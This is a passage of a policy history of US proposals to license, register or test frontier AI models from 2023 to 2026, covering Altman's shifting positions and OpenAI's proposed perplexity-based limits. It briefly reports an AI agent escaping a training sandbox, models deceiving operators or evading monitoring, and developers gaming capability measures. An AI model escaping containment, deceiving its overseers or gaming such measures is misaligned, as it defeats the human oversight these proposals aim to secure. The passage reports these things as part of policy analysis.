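The framework gave children only half a sentence, but they later became a much larger subject. In September 2023 Hawley asked Smith to raise the minimum age for Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which both men believed was 13, and told him not to use children as "your guinea pig". Smith would not commit to raising it and argued that a 14-year-old should be able to get help with algebra. According to Morrison Foerster's *Social Links* (2025), a bill that Hawley and Blumenthal proposed two years later would bar minors from companion chatbots and impose criminal penalties for systems that engage children in sexual or self-harm discussions. In April 2026 Schatz and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, proposed a milder alternative, the CHATBOT Act. It would require AI companies to build family accounts that let parents control how their children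 use chatbots, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026).

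## Agency and licensing proposals in Washington, 2023 and 2024

The law firm Pillsbury counted four senators who supported a federal AI agency at the May 2023 hearing: Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker. Welch co-sponsored a bill for a new agency on 18 May, and Graham introduced another with Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, on 27 July. Both bills dealt with online platforms, and neither would have required developers to get frontier models approved. In 2024, another group of senators proposed ways to approve frontier models, using a compute threshold from an executive order by President Biden.

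| Proposal | What it covers | Approval | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Platform Commission Act, May 2023 | Online platforms | None | Introduced |
| Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, July 2023 | The largest online platforms | License to operate, granted automatically | Introduced |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Models above 10^26 operations | None, only reports | In force until January 2025 |
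| Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework, April 2024 | Certain models above 10^26 operations | License before release | Published for comment |
| Senate AI roadmap, May 2024 | AI in general | None | Advice to committees |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024 | Certain models above 10^26 operations | Government may block release | Introduced |

### Two commissions for online platforms

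Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, first introduced the Digital Platform Commission Act in 2022, the year before Altman's testimony. Axios' *Bennet updates digital agency bill* (2023) reported that his idea for an agency gained momentum after the hearing and that the new version addressed AI more explicitly. The findings in the U.S. Senate's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023) state that generative AI could magnify harms that platforms already cause, such as disinformation and the loss of privacy. Under the bill, a five-member commission would regulate the platforms.

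A chatbot could count as a platform under this bill, because the definition includes services that offer users "content primarily generated by algorithmic processes". But the strictest rules, such as audits of algorithms and public risk assessments, were for "systemically important" platforms, which must have "significant engagement among users". ChatGPT would probably not have been covered by those rules, because its users in 2023 mostly talked to the model and not to each other. The bill also required the commission only to decide, within 180 days of getting its first three members, whether to write those rules.

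The bill does not require a license. The word "licensee" appears once, in a clause about publishing reports, and seems to be left over from older communications law. The commission could order a company to stop breaking the rules and fine it up to 15 percent of its yearly global revenue. People harmed by a violation could sue, as Hawley had wanted. These provisions apply to online services, so a developer could train any model without the commission's involvement.

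The commission also might not have been as nimble as the agency Marcus had described. It could have written rules itself, but the bill would also have set up an 18-member council, with a third of its members from the platforms, to draft codes of conduct. The council would have had to wait at least 180 days before voting on a code, and the public would then have had at least 45 days to comment. A code would therefore have taken more than seven months, about as long as OpenAI had spent adjusting GPT-4 before its release.

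Warren and Graham proposed a license in their Senate bill, the *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023*. At the May hearing, Graham had compared AI to nuclear power, where a company needs permission before it builds. Under the bill, however, the licensing office "shall grant a license" to every operator of a platform that the new commission has designated as dominant, without requiring the operator to pass a test or submit a safety case. The operator's top executives would certify each year that it was following the bill's rules on matters such as privacy and content moderation, and could go to prison for up to five years for lying.

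The threat of losing the license was all that remained of Graham's idea. *Warren, Graham Unveil Bipartisan Bill to Rein in Big Tech* (2023), from the Office of Senator Warren, presented revocation as a punishment for companies that repeatedly break the law. The commission would consider whether an operator's illegal conduct had been repeated and egregious, whether it had caused significant harm, and whether the operator had done anything about the causes. The operator had up to 180 days to respond to a petition for revocation, the commission had up to another 180 days to rule, and the license would end a year after that, so the process could take almost two years even without a court challenge. The commission could issue orders and fines sooner, but only for breaches of the bill's rules, none of which required testing a model for dangerous capabilities.

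The license also depended on size. A company without publicly traded shares would have needed one only if its platform had at least 25 million monthly users in the United States, or 75,000 business users. The company also had to have either more than $30 billion in assets or yearly earnings, or a billion monthly users worldwide. OpenAI probably fell short, because the test counted assets or earnings rather than the value investors placed on a company. Google would have needed a license for its search engine, regardless of what its AI models could do. A laboratory with a very dangerous model and no users would not have needed one.

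Lenhart (2023), in *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency For AI and Other Digital Things*, called the bill the first outline of an agency like the one Altman and Marcus had discussed. She thought its definition of a platform would probably include generative AI tools, because the definition covers services that answer users' queries from a large volume of information. Smaller companies would not need a license but would still owe users a duty of care under the privacy rules. Lenhart noted that licensing by size protects new entrants but ignores a product's risk, while licensing by risk can keep new entrants out.

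The bill also contained two small provisions on AI. The commission could require dominant platforms to notify it of AI techniques they had made available to the public, and a temporary advisory board would recommend rules on AI. The notice would be a form of registration, but it would come too late to prevent a release.

Neither bill got out of committee. AGORA's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023) marks Bennet's bill as defunct. LegiScan's *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (2023) shows no action on Warren and Graham's bill after its referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day they introduced it.

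### The executive order and the 10^26 threshold

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, set the computing threshold that later proposals used. Section 4.2 of the order (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2023) required developers to report to the government when they trained, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and how it performed in safety tests. A lower threshold of 10^23 operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Both thresholds were to apply until the Commerce Department defined its own criteria.

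The order required registration but did not let any official refuse a training run or a release. Registration began before training, so it gave the government earlier notice than a license for release would have.

*Frontier AI Regulation* had already considered the same figure, but that does not prove that the White House took it from the paper. The figure was high enough to exclude existing models, which made it easy for companies to accept, but the duty would therefore apply fully only to later models.

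The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and compares it with the order Trump signed in June 2026. The 2026 order encourages companies to give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before release. It explicitly prohibits licensing or preclearance requirements, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Biden's order had made the reports compulsory and left licensing for Congress to consider.

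### A license for four extreme risks

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney (R-Utah), Jack Reed (D-Rhode Island), Jerry Moran (R-Kansas) and Angus King (I-Maine) proposed the kind of license that the platform bills lacked. Their framework, reproduced in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), dealt only with biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. It would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The senators credited this threshold to Biden's order and wanted the government to re-evaluate it regularly.

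This was far more definite than the Blumenthal–Hawley framework of seven months earlier, which set no numerical threshold. But because a model had to meet both conditions, a specialized biology model trained with 10^24 operations would fall outside the rule, however dangerous it was. Biden's lower threshold for biological data would have covered it. The senators left out that threshold, which was the best available answer to Brad Smith's example of a small model that helps someone create a pandemic virus.

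Developers would have to notify the government before training a frontier model. During development they would have to build in safeguards against the four risks and protect the model from theft. They would need a license only to release the model, after an evaluation of whether its safeguards were sufficient. Companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing power would report big customers and verify their identities, so the government could learn of a training run even if the developer did not report it.

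The license would come in tiers. A developer could publish the weights of a low-risk model, but might have to limit a riskier one to vetted customers or a restricted public release. An agency could then approve a model for use on the developer's own servers without approving the release of its weights, which nobody could reverse. Blumenthal and Hawley's proposal had not addressed open models.

The senators listed four options for who would issue the licenses, without choosing one: the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or a body drawn from several agencies. The interagency body would resemble the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), through which several departments jointly review foreign investments in American companies for security risks. It could borrow weapons experts from the departments that already employ them, which would largely answer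 Montgomery's objection that a new regulator would lack expertise. The senators' argument for a new agency was that frontier models pose risks no existing agency is set up to handle.

The narrow list of risks made the evaluation easier to define but left out one of Altman's main concerns. The only dangerous-capability test he had described to Kennedy was whether a model could copy itself and escape. The framework's evaluation "would only consider" safeguards against the four named risks, so a model that failed Altman's test might still get a license, unless officials treated self-copying as a cyber threat. A license meant to stop terrorists also would not necessarily cover catastrophes that no one intended. In its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers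 of advanced AI, praised the senators for addressing extreme risks but argued that an autonomous system could cause a catastrophe even when the people using it meant well.

The framework was a letter to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group, not a bill. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, Senator Reed's office invited comments until 17 May and said the proposal covered only models "still yet to be developed".

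### The Senate leadership's roadmap

The leaders of the Senate AI Working Group, headed by the Democratic majority leader, Chuck Schumer, published their own conclusions on 15 May, two days before that deadline. *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI innovation outside defense. *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found few explicit guardrails in the 31-page roadmap and a preference for examining how existing regulations could apply to AI.

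The roadmap did not recommend licensing frontier models. The closest it came was asking Senate committees for a framework that "specifies what circumstances would warrant a requirement of pre-deployment evaluation", as quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Senate groups roadmap is call to action on AI innovation* (2024). It left this question to the committees, although Romney and his colleagues had already proposed an answer, with a threshold and a list of risks.

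In the meantime, companies were to test their own systems and hold back any that could not meet industry standards, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *All-In on AI* (2024). This kept Altman's idea that a model should pass tests before release, but let the industry set the standards and each company decide whether it had met them. The group also encouraged committees to consider rules based on what AI systems can do. Altman had also preferred a threshold based on capabilities rather than compute, but he wanted an agency to enforce it.

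### The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act

Romney, Reed, Moran and King turned their framework into a bill in December 2024, joined by Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat. The findings in the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) cite a September 2023 hearing on threats to national security, held by a different committee from the one that heard Altman. The bill is at least as closely tied to that national security work as to his testimony.

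The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (AGORA, 2024) kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, added radiological weapons to the list of risks, and placed an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The office would design an evaluation, and developers would run it and report the results. It could then ask for more material before judging whether the developer had done enough to reduce the risks. The office could hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules on appointment and pay, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff. The bill authorized $50 million for the office, compared with the $500 million a year that Warren and Graham had wanted for their commission.

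The evaluation would measure how much a model increased the danger over a baseline, defined as what a person could do without any model covered by the bill. Therefore, if one approved model turned out to help with weapons, a second developer could not defend a similar model by pointing out that the help was already available. But models trained with less than 10^26 operations would count toward the baseline, so as these smaller models improved, a larger one would have to be more dangerous to show an increase.

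The Under Secretary of Commerce in charge of the office could prohibit a release after a review of up to 90 days. A refused developer would get an explanation and could ask for a second review, also within 90 days, or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years, and other violations could bring fines of up to $1 million a day. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, a full year of these fines would total $365 million, while the 15 percent maximum in the platform bills would be $1.5 billion. The prison term was therefore probably a stronger deterrent than the fines.

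The Office of Senator Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* compared the evaluations to CFIUS reviews. The comparison is apt because the bill had replaced the framework's license with a veto. A developer had to evaluate its model and notify the office, but the office could choose not to review it. The bill banned releasing a model only if the office had prohibited it, and did not expressly require a developer to wait out the 90 days. Unless regulations added a waiting period, a company might have published a model's weights the day after sending its notice, whereas the April framework would have required it to get a license first. The bill also dropped the framework's tiers.

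The definition of a covered model also had a gap, because it included only a model that "is accessible to users in the United States", which an unreleased model is not. Read literally, the duty to test a model before release would begin only after its release. The sponsors obviously did not intend this, and a committee could have fixed it with a one-line amendment. A more deliberate limit was the definition of release as giving access to someone outside the company, which let a developer use a dangerous model internally for as long as it liked.

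Developers would have had to follow federal standards for safety testing and security during training, but would not have needed approval to train. The bill also dropped the framework's explicit duty to notify the government before a training run. Instead, owners of data centers able to perform more than about 10^20 operations per second would have had to report their location and ownership. A center of that size would take about 12 days to reach 10^26 operations at full theoretical capacity, or about 29 days at a more realistic 40 percent. A center half as large could reach the same total in about two months without reporting. Centers that reported would not have had to disclose what they were training, and cloud companies would have had to check the identity only of foreign customers.

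The American Institute of Physics' bill-tracking page for the *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024) lists no action after the bill's introduction on 19 December. That Congress ended 15 days later, when Romney also retired from the Senate.

### Growth, schedules and spacing

None of these texts limited how much training compute could grow in a year, set a schedule of thresholds for future years, or let an agency space out successive models. Regular re-evaluation under the April framework could have raised or lowered the 10^26 threshold, but the threshold only determined which models needed a license. The December bill required the Secretary of Commerce to recommend any changes to its definition at least every two years. If compute kept growing fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured, the largest models would use 25 times as much after two years, and Congress would still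 have to act on the recommendation.

The review office could block a model only for its chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks, so it could not block one for being 20 times larger than the last. The bill also barred the office from requiring tests for any other risks. The Secretary could set timelines for the evaluations and notices, which might have created a waiting period before each release, but a developer could have trained its next model during that time. The sponsors also wanted American companies to "develop and maintain an advantage over foreign adversaries", and a growth limit that applied only to American developers would work against that aim.

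Biden's order and the April framework would at least have given the government some of the information it needs to enforce a growth limit. An official who receives a report before every training run above 10^26 operations can see how quickly the runs are growing. The December bill, which had the strongest penalties of these proposals, did not explicitly require such reports.

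## What Altman and OpenAI said later, 2023 to 2026

On 20 June 2023, TIME reported that OpenAI had been seeking lighter rules in Europe. Two days later, Altman again supported licensing in written answers to senators. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) drew on records that TIME had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. The main records dated from 2022, before ChatGPT came out, when the European Union was still drafting its AI Act.

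### What OpenAI asked for in Europe

The draft act imposed strict duties, including human oversight and traceability, on AI systems it classed as high-risk. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the official record, they worried that general-purpose systems would fall into the high-risk class by default. In September the company followed up with a seven-page white paper. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote, though it accepted that people could use the model for high-risk purposes.

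In the white paper, OpenAI proposed dropping an amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for authentic human work. It thought labeling the output and telling users they were dealing with an AI would be enough. It wanted exemptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions for a person to select from. It also wanted to update models quickly for safety reasons, without waiting for officials to assess the change.

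In June 2023, the European Parliament approved a text without the amendment. This text gave the makers of "foundation models", powerful systems trained on large amounts of data, a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported this separate category. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. But Microsoft and Google had lobbied in the same direction, so it is unclear from the documents how much OpenAI influenced the result.

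OpenAI did not dispute the documents in its reply to TIME. A spokesperson said that EU policymakers had asked for the paper, that the act had changed a great deal since then, and that OpenAI supported the EU's goal of safe AI. In May, Altman had told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the act. He later said it had no plans to leave.

Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI asked politicians for regulation and boasted about its safety measures, but said no when anyone proposed making those measures a legal minimum. This fairly describes how the company treated a binding rule once one was proposed. Still, the lobbying did not flatly contradict the Senate testimony, because OpenAI argued in Brussels that the models of 2022 were not dangerous in themselves, and Altman told senators that licensing was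 meant for later ones.

In March 2023, an OpenAI employee told Commission officials that "learning by operating", the company's term for releasing models and adjusting them as the public uses them, was "of great importance". A release license is harder to reconcile with that statement, because it postpones this kind of learning until an official approves the release.

### Altman's return to the Senate

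Altman next testified to Congress on 8 May 2025, this time before the Senate Commerce Committee (*Winning the AI Race*, 2025). The senators were largely friendly and deferential, according to Goldman's *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (2025). The other witnesses were Brad Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chip company AMD and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power.

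Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, asked how harmful it would be if America went "down the road of the EU" and created a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous," according to the machine-generated transcript on Coconote, a note-taking service. He made no exception for the most capable models, the only ones he had wanted to license in 2023.

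Cruz's question conflated mandatory evaluation with prior approval. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to evaluate them, but not to get official approval before release. "Prior approval" better describes what Altman had proposed to the Senate two years earlier.

Altman still supported some regulation, listing "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" among the things the country needed to stay ahead, but he did not say there what it would contain. In an exchange recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked the witnesses whether they needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to support the development of standards. Su, Intrator and Smith said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

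| Subject | Altman in May 2023 | Altman in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | The most capable models should have to pass specific tests | A "heavy-handed prior approval" process would be "disastrous" |
| Who makes the rules work | A new agency that could grant and revoke licenses | No agency proposed in these answers |
| Standards | The government should bring experts together to write safety standards and keep them up to date | Federal standards "can be helpful" but are not needed |
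| Speed | A new agency might slow American industry and let China move faster | Regulation should "not slow us down" |

The last row changed least. In 2023 Altman treated slower progress as a risk to manage while setting up an agency, and in 2025 it had become a reason not to have any prior approval.

### Why the answer changed

Altman may have changed his mind. If so, he would probably have pointed to something he had learned since 2023, such as evidence that tests for dangerous capabilities did not work or that the models were safer than he had feared. He mentioned nothing like that in his answers to Cruz and Cantwell, and by late 2026 he was worried enough about advanced AI to propose limits on it. He may have come to think that requiring government approval does more harm than good, but the evidence for that is the 2025 answer itself.

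The change in circumstances is much easier to document. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) noted that a different party was in power at the second hearing. President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI policy, guessed in a comment reproduced in Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* that Altman was "doing his best to represent his business and fit in with the vibes". Any AI company would also prefer to sell a new model without waiting for an official's approval.

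Brad Smith's testimony supports this explanation. Smith had supported licensing in September 2023, but in May 2025, according to Lima-Strong (2025) in *Transcript*, he joined the other three executives in urging lawmakers to take a hands-off approach. Two executives at different companies are more likely to have responded to the same political change than to have separately lost faith in licensing.

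There is also good evidence for a third possibility, that Altman's 2023 proposal was narrower than people remember and the two answers conflict less than they seem to. He had told senators that licensing was not for the models of the day, and his prepared text offered registration as an alternative. *Governance of superintelligence*, the post he wrote with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever that May, warned against "applying similar standards to technology far below this bar", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. Someone with those views could oppose an approval process for AI in general without contradiction.

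But even a narrow licensing scheme requires prior approval, and Altman didn't defend it when Cruz gave him the chance. The models had also improved for two years, so the later systems he had wanted to license were closer. In his prepared statement for the hearing, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), Altman called artificial general intelligence "a weakly defined term". If licenses are meant for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, and nobody can say where it begins, supporters of licensing can always say it is too early to require them.

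Political and commercial circumstances therefore explain most of the change. Because the 2023 proposal was narrow, Altman could give the new answer without formally withdrawing the old one.

His remarks in September 2026 fit this reading. By then the administration was reviewing advanced models before release if companies volunteered them. In an interview with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, Altman called the review of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at its "critical" level for cyber capabilities, which under the company's rules requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. Altman was again supporting government review before release, but in this process no official could refuse permission.

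### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

OpenAI changed its public position again that autumn, this time going further than the administration was asking. In early September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that AI systems would soon be able to improve themselves without human help. He called for "extreme caution" and expected laboratories to slow down voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). The same month, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, an isolated environment. Altman had rejected a fixed six-month pause in 2023 but expected that a stop of this kind would be needed one day.

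On 30 November Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a proposal for the whole industry. Downes (2026), in a piece of the same title, quotes its two principles. There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable.

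Altman's 2023 license proposal was about particular dangers, while the new proposal is about the size of the gap between AI and people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports Altman and Brockman's argument that an AI far enough beyond human understanding might be beyond human control, even if it were perfectly aligned, with the goals its makers intended. On this view, a model could pass every test for a listed danger and still be too capable to build.

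They also wanted the rules to be shared, so that cautious laboratories would not fall behind. OpenAI said its own September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A company that has just paused alone has a commercial reason to want its rivals to stop at the same point. The proposal could still be sincere, since the same reasoning would persuade a company that cared only about safety.

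Constantin points out that the post does not say where the first limit should be. Downes, a Canadian education researcher, called the post a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair reading, but Pachocki had been more specific a week earlier.

### Perplexity as the yardstick

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Testers run it on text it has not seen and average the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. With the sign reversed, this average is the log-perplexity, also called the pretraining loss, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69, using natural logarithms, and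 a perplexity of 2.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" once models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. He did not know what those capabilities would be, and thought developers might not be testing for them. He proposed that laboratories commit to "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

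Perplexity avoids the main weakness of each trigger Altman discussed with Jon Ossoff in 2023. It reflects better algorithms as well as more computation, which training compute does not, and it does not require anyone to foresee dangerous capabilities, as a list of them would. Developers can also forecast perplexity, so they would usually know before a training run that a model was likely to cross the limit.

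OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), the research group METR analyzed these figures and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. A drop of 0.05 would take more than two years at the old rate but takes about four months at the new one. If the industry set its limits 0.05 apart, developers could therefore reach a new limit three times a year, and how long they waited at each would depend on the safety work.

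The measure does not yet allow comparisons between companies. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the score per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 9. If one splits the passage into 12 tokens and the other into 15, their losses per token are 0.75 and 0.6, and a limit at 0.7 would stop only the second. Measuring the loss per character would remove this difference, but the companies would also have to use the same test passages, and OpenAI took its passages from its private code.

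Other critics questioned how to interpret the scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord thought the sudden acceleration might be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely, though OpenAI admits that its test set was small. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI, objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. If so, nobody could say which capabilities a limit at 0.69 would exclude, even though the limit would be easy to measure.

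### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures in return for OpenAI's and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it to set a limit.

First, it leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks such as writing code and learns from feedback. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), gives Kaplan's examples, all OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's composite measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3.

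The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that a developer could deliberately make the number look worse. People who cheat on a benchmark normally try to raise their score, but a company facing a limit wants its model to seem weaker than it is. Kaplan thinks a developer could do this by changing the training method, with almost no harm to the finished model. For instance, it might leave some code out of the first stage of training and teach programming in the second.

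Third, a limit on the first stage would push companies to put more effort into the second, where Kaplan sees a greater risk that models will learn to behave in ways their makers did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and Kaplan reports evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights a related point from Kaplan's post, that laboratories could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train and then advance in one large step when the limit moved.

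The first drawback is serious but fixable, because Pachocki had asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Those other measurements matter a great deal, since by Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's figures, loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models improved greatly. The second drawback is worse for a voluntary agreement, because a company could technically comply with the limit while defeating its purpose, and its rivals might never find out.

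Kaplan wants developers to track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, as well as loss. These three measures relate more directly to the danger than loss does, but they are harder to measure.

### An agreement among laboratories

In 2023 Altman wanted an agency that could refuse or revoke licenses, but the 2026 proposal gives nobody that power. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say who would check that laboratories kept to the limits, or what would happen to one that didn't. A developer would have to demonstrate its safeguards, but perhaps only to competing developers, who may want to exceed the same limit themselves.

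The limits Pachocki asked for would apply during development, earlier than most of Altman's licensing tests, which a model would have had to pass before deployment. A company could not train a model that crossed the limits, even for its own use. This matters more once companies use their newest models to build the next ones.

The proposal also comes closer to a limit on pace. Under the 2023 license, each company could have advanced as fast as it passed its own tests. Under common limits, all frontier companies would stop at the same capability limit until monitoring improved enough to lift it. But the proposal does not set the annual rate limit that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had suggested in 2023. The limits would not slow anyone down if researchers reached every monitoring milestone on time, but they would permanently stop progress past the first limit if researchers never reached the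 first milestone.

OpenAI does not appear to have asked Congress to make any of this law. Pachocki wanted "an industry standard", and Altman and Brockman addressed their commitment to "every frontier lab". Mowshowitz reports that when Altman endorsed Pachocki's essay, he connected it to the White House Accords, a voluntary agreement under which laboratories had promised to develop safety standards. In September Altman had gone a little further and told the United Nations Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. He and Brockman also wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they did not propose a body to make or enforce that decision.

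## The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025

On 29 September 2025, two years after their framework, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the bill S. 2938. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would require developers of very large models to take part in a federal testing program, and would bar them from releasing a model if they refused. The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, where Altman had said in May 2025 that a "heavy-handed prior approval" process would be disastrous. The bill gives no official the power to reject a model, however badly the model does in the tests, although some news reports described the bill as an approval process.

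### From the threshold to the expiry date

The bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure from Biden's executive order. Computation that a model uses after training doesn't count. Hawley and Blumenthal did not include the second condition that Romney and his colleagues had added about what the model was for. Like Romney's group, they left out Biden's lower threshold for biological data.

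The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if a joint resolution approving it became law. That is as hard as passing a new statute, so the threshold would probably stay the same while models grow. Over the program's seven years, frontier training runs would become about 78,000 times larger at the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI has measured. Growth that fast may well not last, but even tripling each year would make them about 2,200 times larger. The rule was written for a few leading companies but could end up covering many ordinary ones.

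A covered developer is anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for interstate or foreign commerce, "including by taking steps to initiate a training run", so the duties can begin before the model exists. They can also apply to a startup that downloads a very large model with public weights and substantially alters it, even if the startup spent little on training. The bill has no exemption for small companies.

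Each covered developer must participate in the program and, "on request", give the Secretary the materials the program needs, which may include the system's code, training data, weights, and details of its architecture and training. Biden's order had required only reports, but developers had to report large training runs without being asked. S. 2938 imposes no such duty, so officials would have to find out about a run before they could ask about it.

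The Department of Energy would have 90 days from enactment to set up the program. The program would "offer standardized and classified testing", have testers as skilled as real attackers look for weaknesses, and arrange independent assessments where feasible. The tests would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", such as a loss of control, weaponization by a foreign adversary, a threat to critical infrastructure, or a system deceiving its operators. Each developer would get a formal report on the risks found. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that the department has national security expertise and runs some of the world's most capable supercomputers. The department is not independent, though, because its secretary serves in the president's cabinet.

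The bill forbids anyone to deploy an advanced system without meeting these duties. Deploying means providing access to the system outside the developer's custody, and includes publishing the weights. A company could still use the system internally, as it could have under the bill that Romney and his colleagues introduced in December 2024.

S. 2938 sets a fine of at least $1 million a day for refusing to participate, withholding materials or deploying unlawfully. The December 2024 bill capped the fine at $1 million a day but also included prison terms, which S. 2938 lacks. Biometric Update said the fine would hurt even the largest companies. Because the bill sets no maximum, a company willing to pay $1 million a day for a valuable enough model could not know in advance what breaking the law would cost.

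Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, and update it every year. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and "licensing requirements". It would also have to propose continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, and suggest any new office, agency or funding that permanent oversight may need. If the program opened on the 90th day, the department would have nine months to test models and write the plan, so the plan might rest on a single generation of models. The plan would not bind developers until Congress passed another law. Without such a law or a renewal by Congress, the program would end after seven years.

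### Whether a model can fail

The bill bans deployment only when a developer has failed to participate or to hand over what the Secretary requested. It sets no passing score and does not require developers to fix the faults that testers find, so a model that helped a novice make a pathogen could go on sale as long as its developer had cooperated. S. 2938 is therefore in substance a registration scheme with compulsory inspection, not a license. The December 2024 bill had fewer routine controls but would have let an official prohibit such a release.

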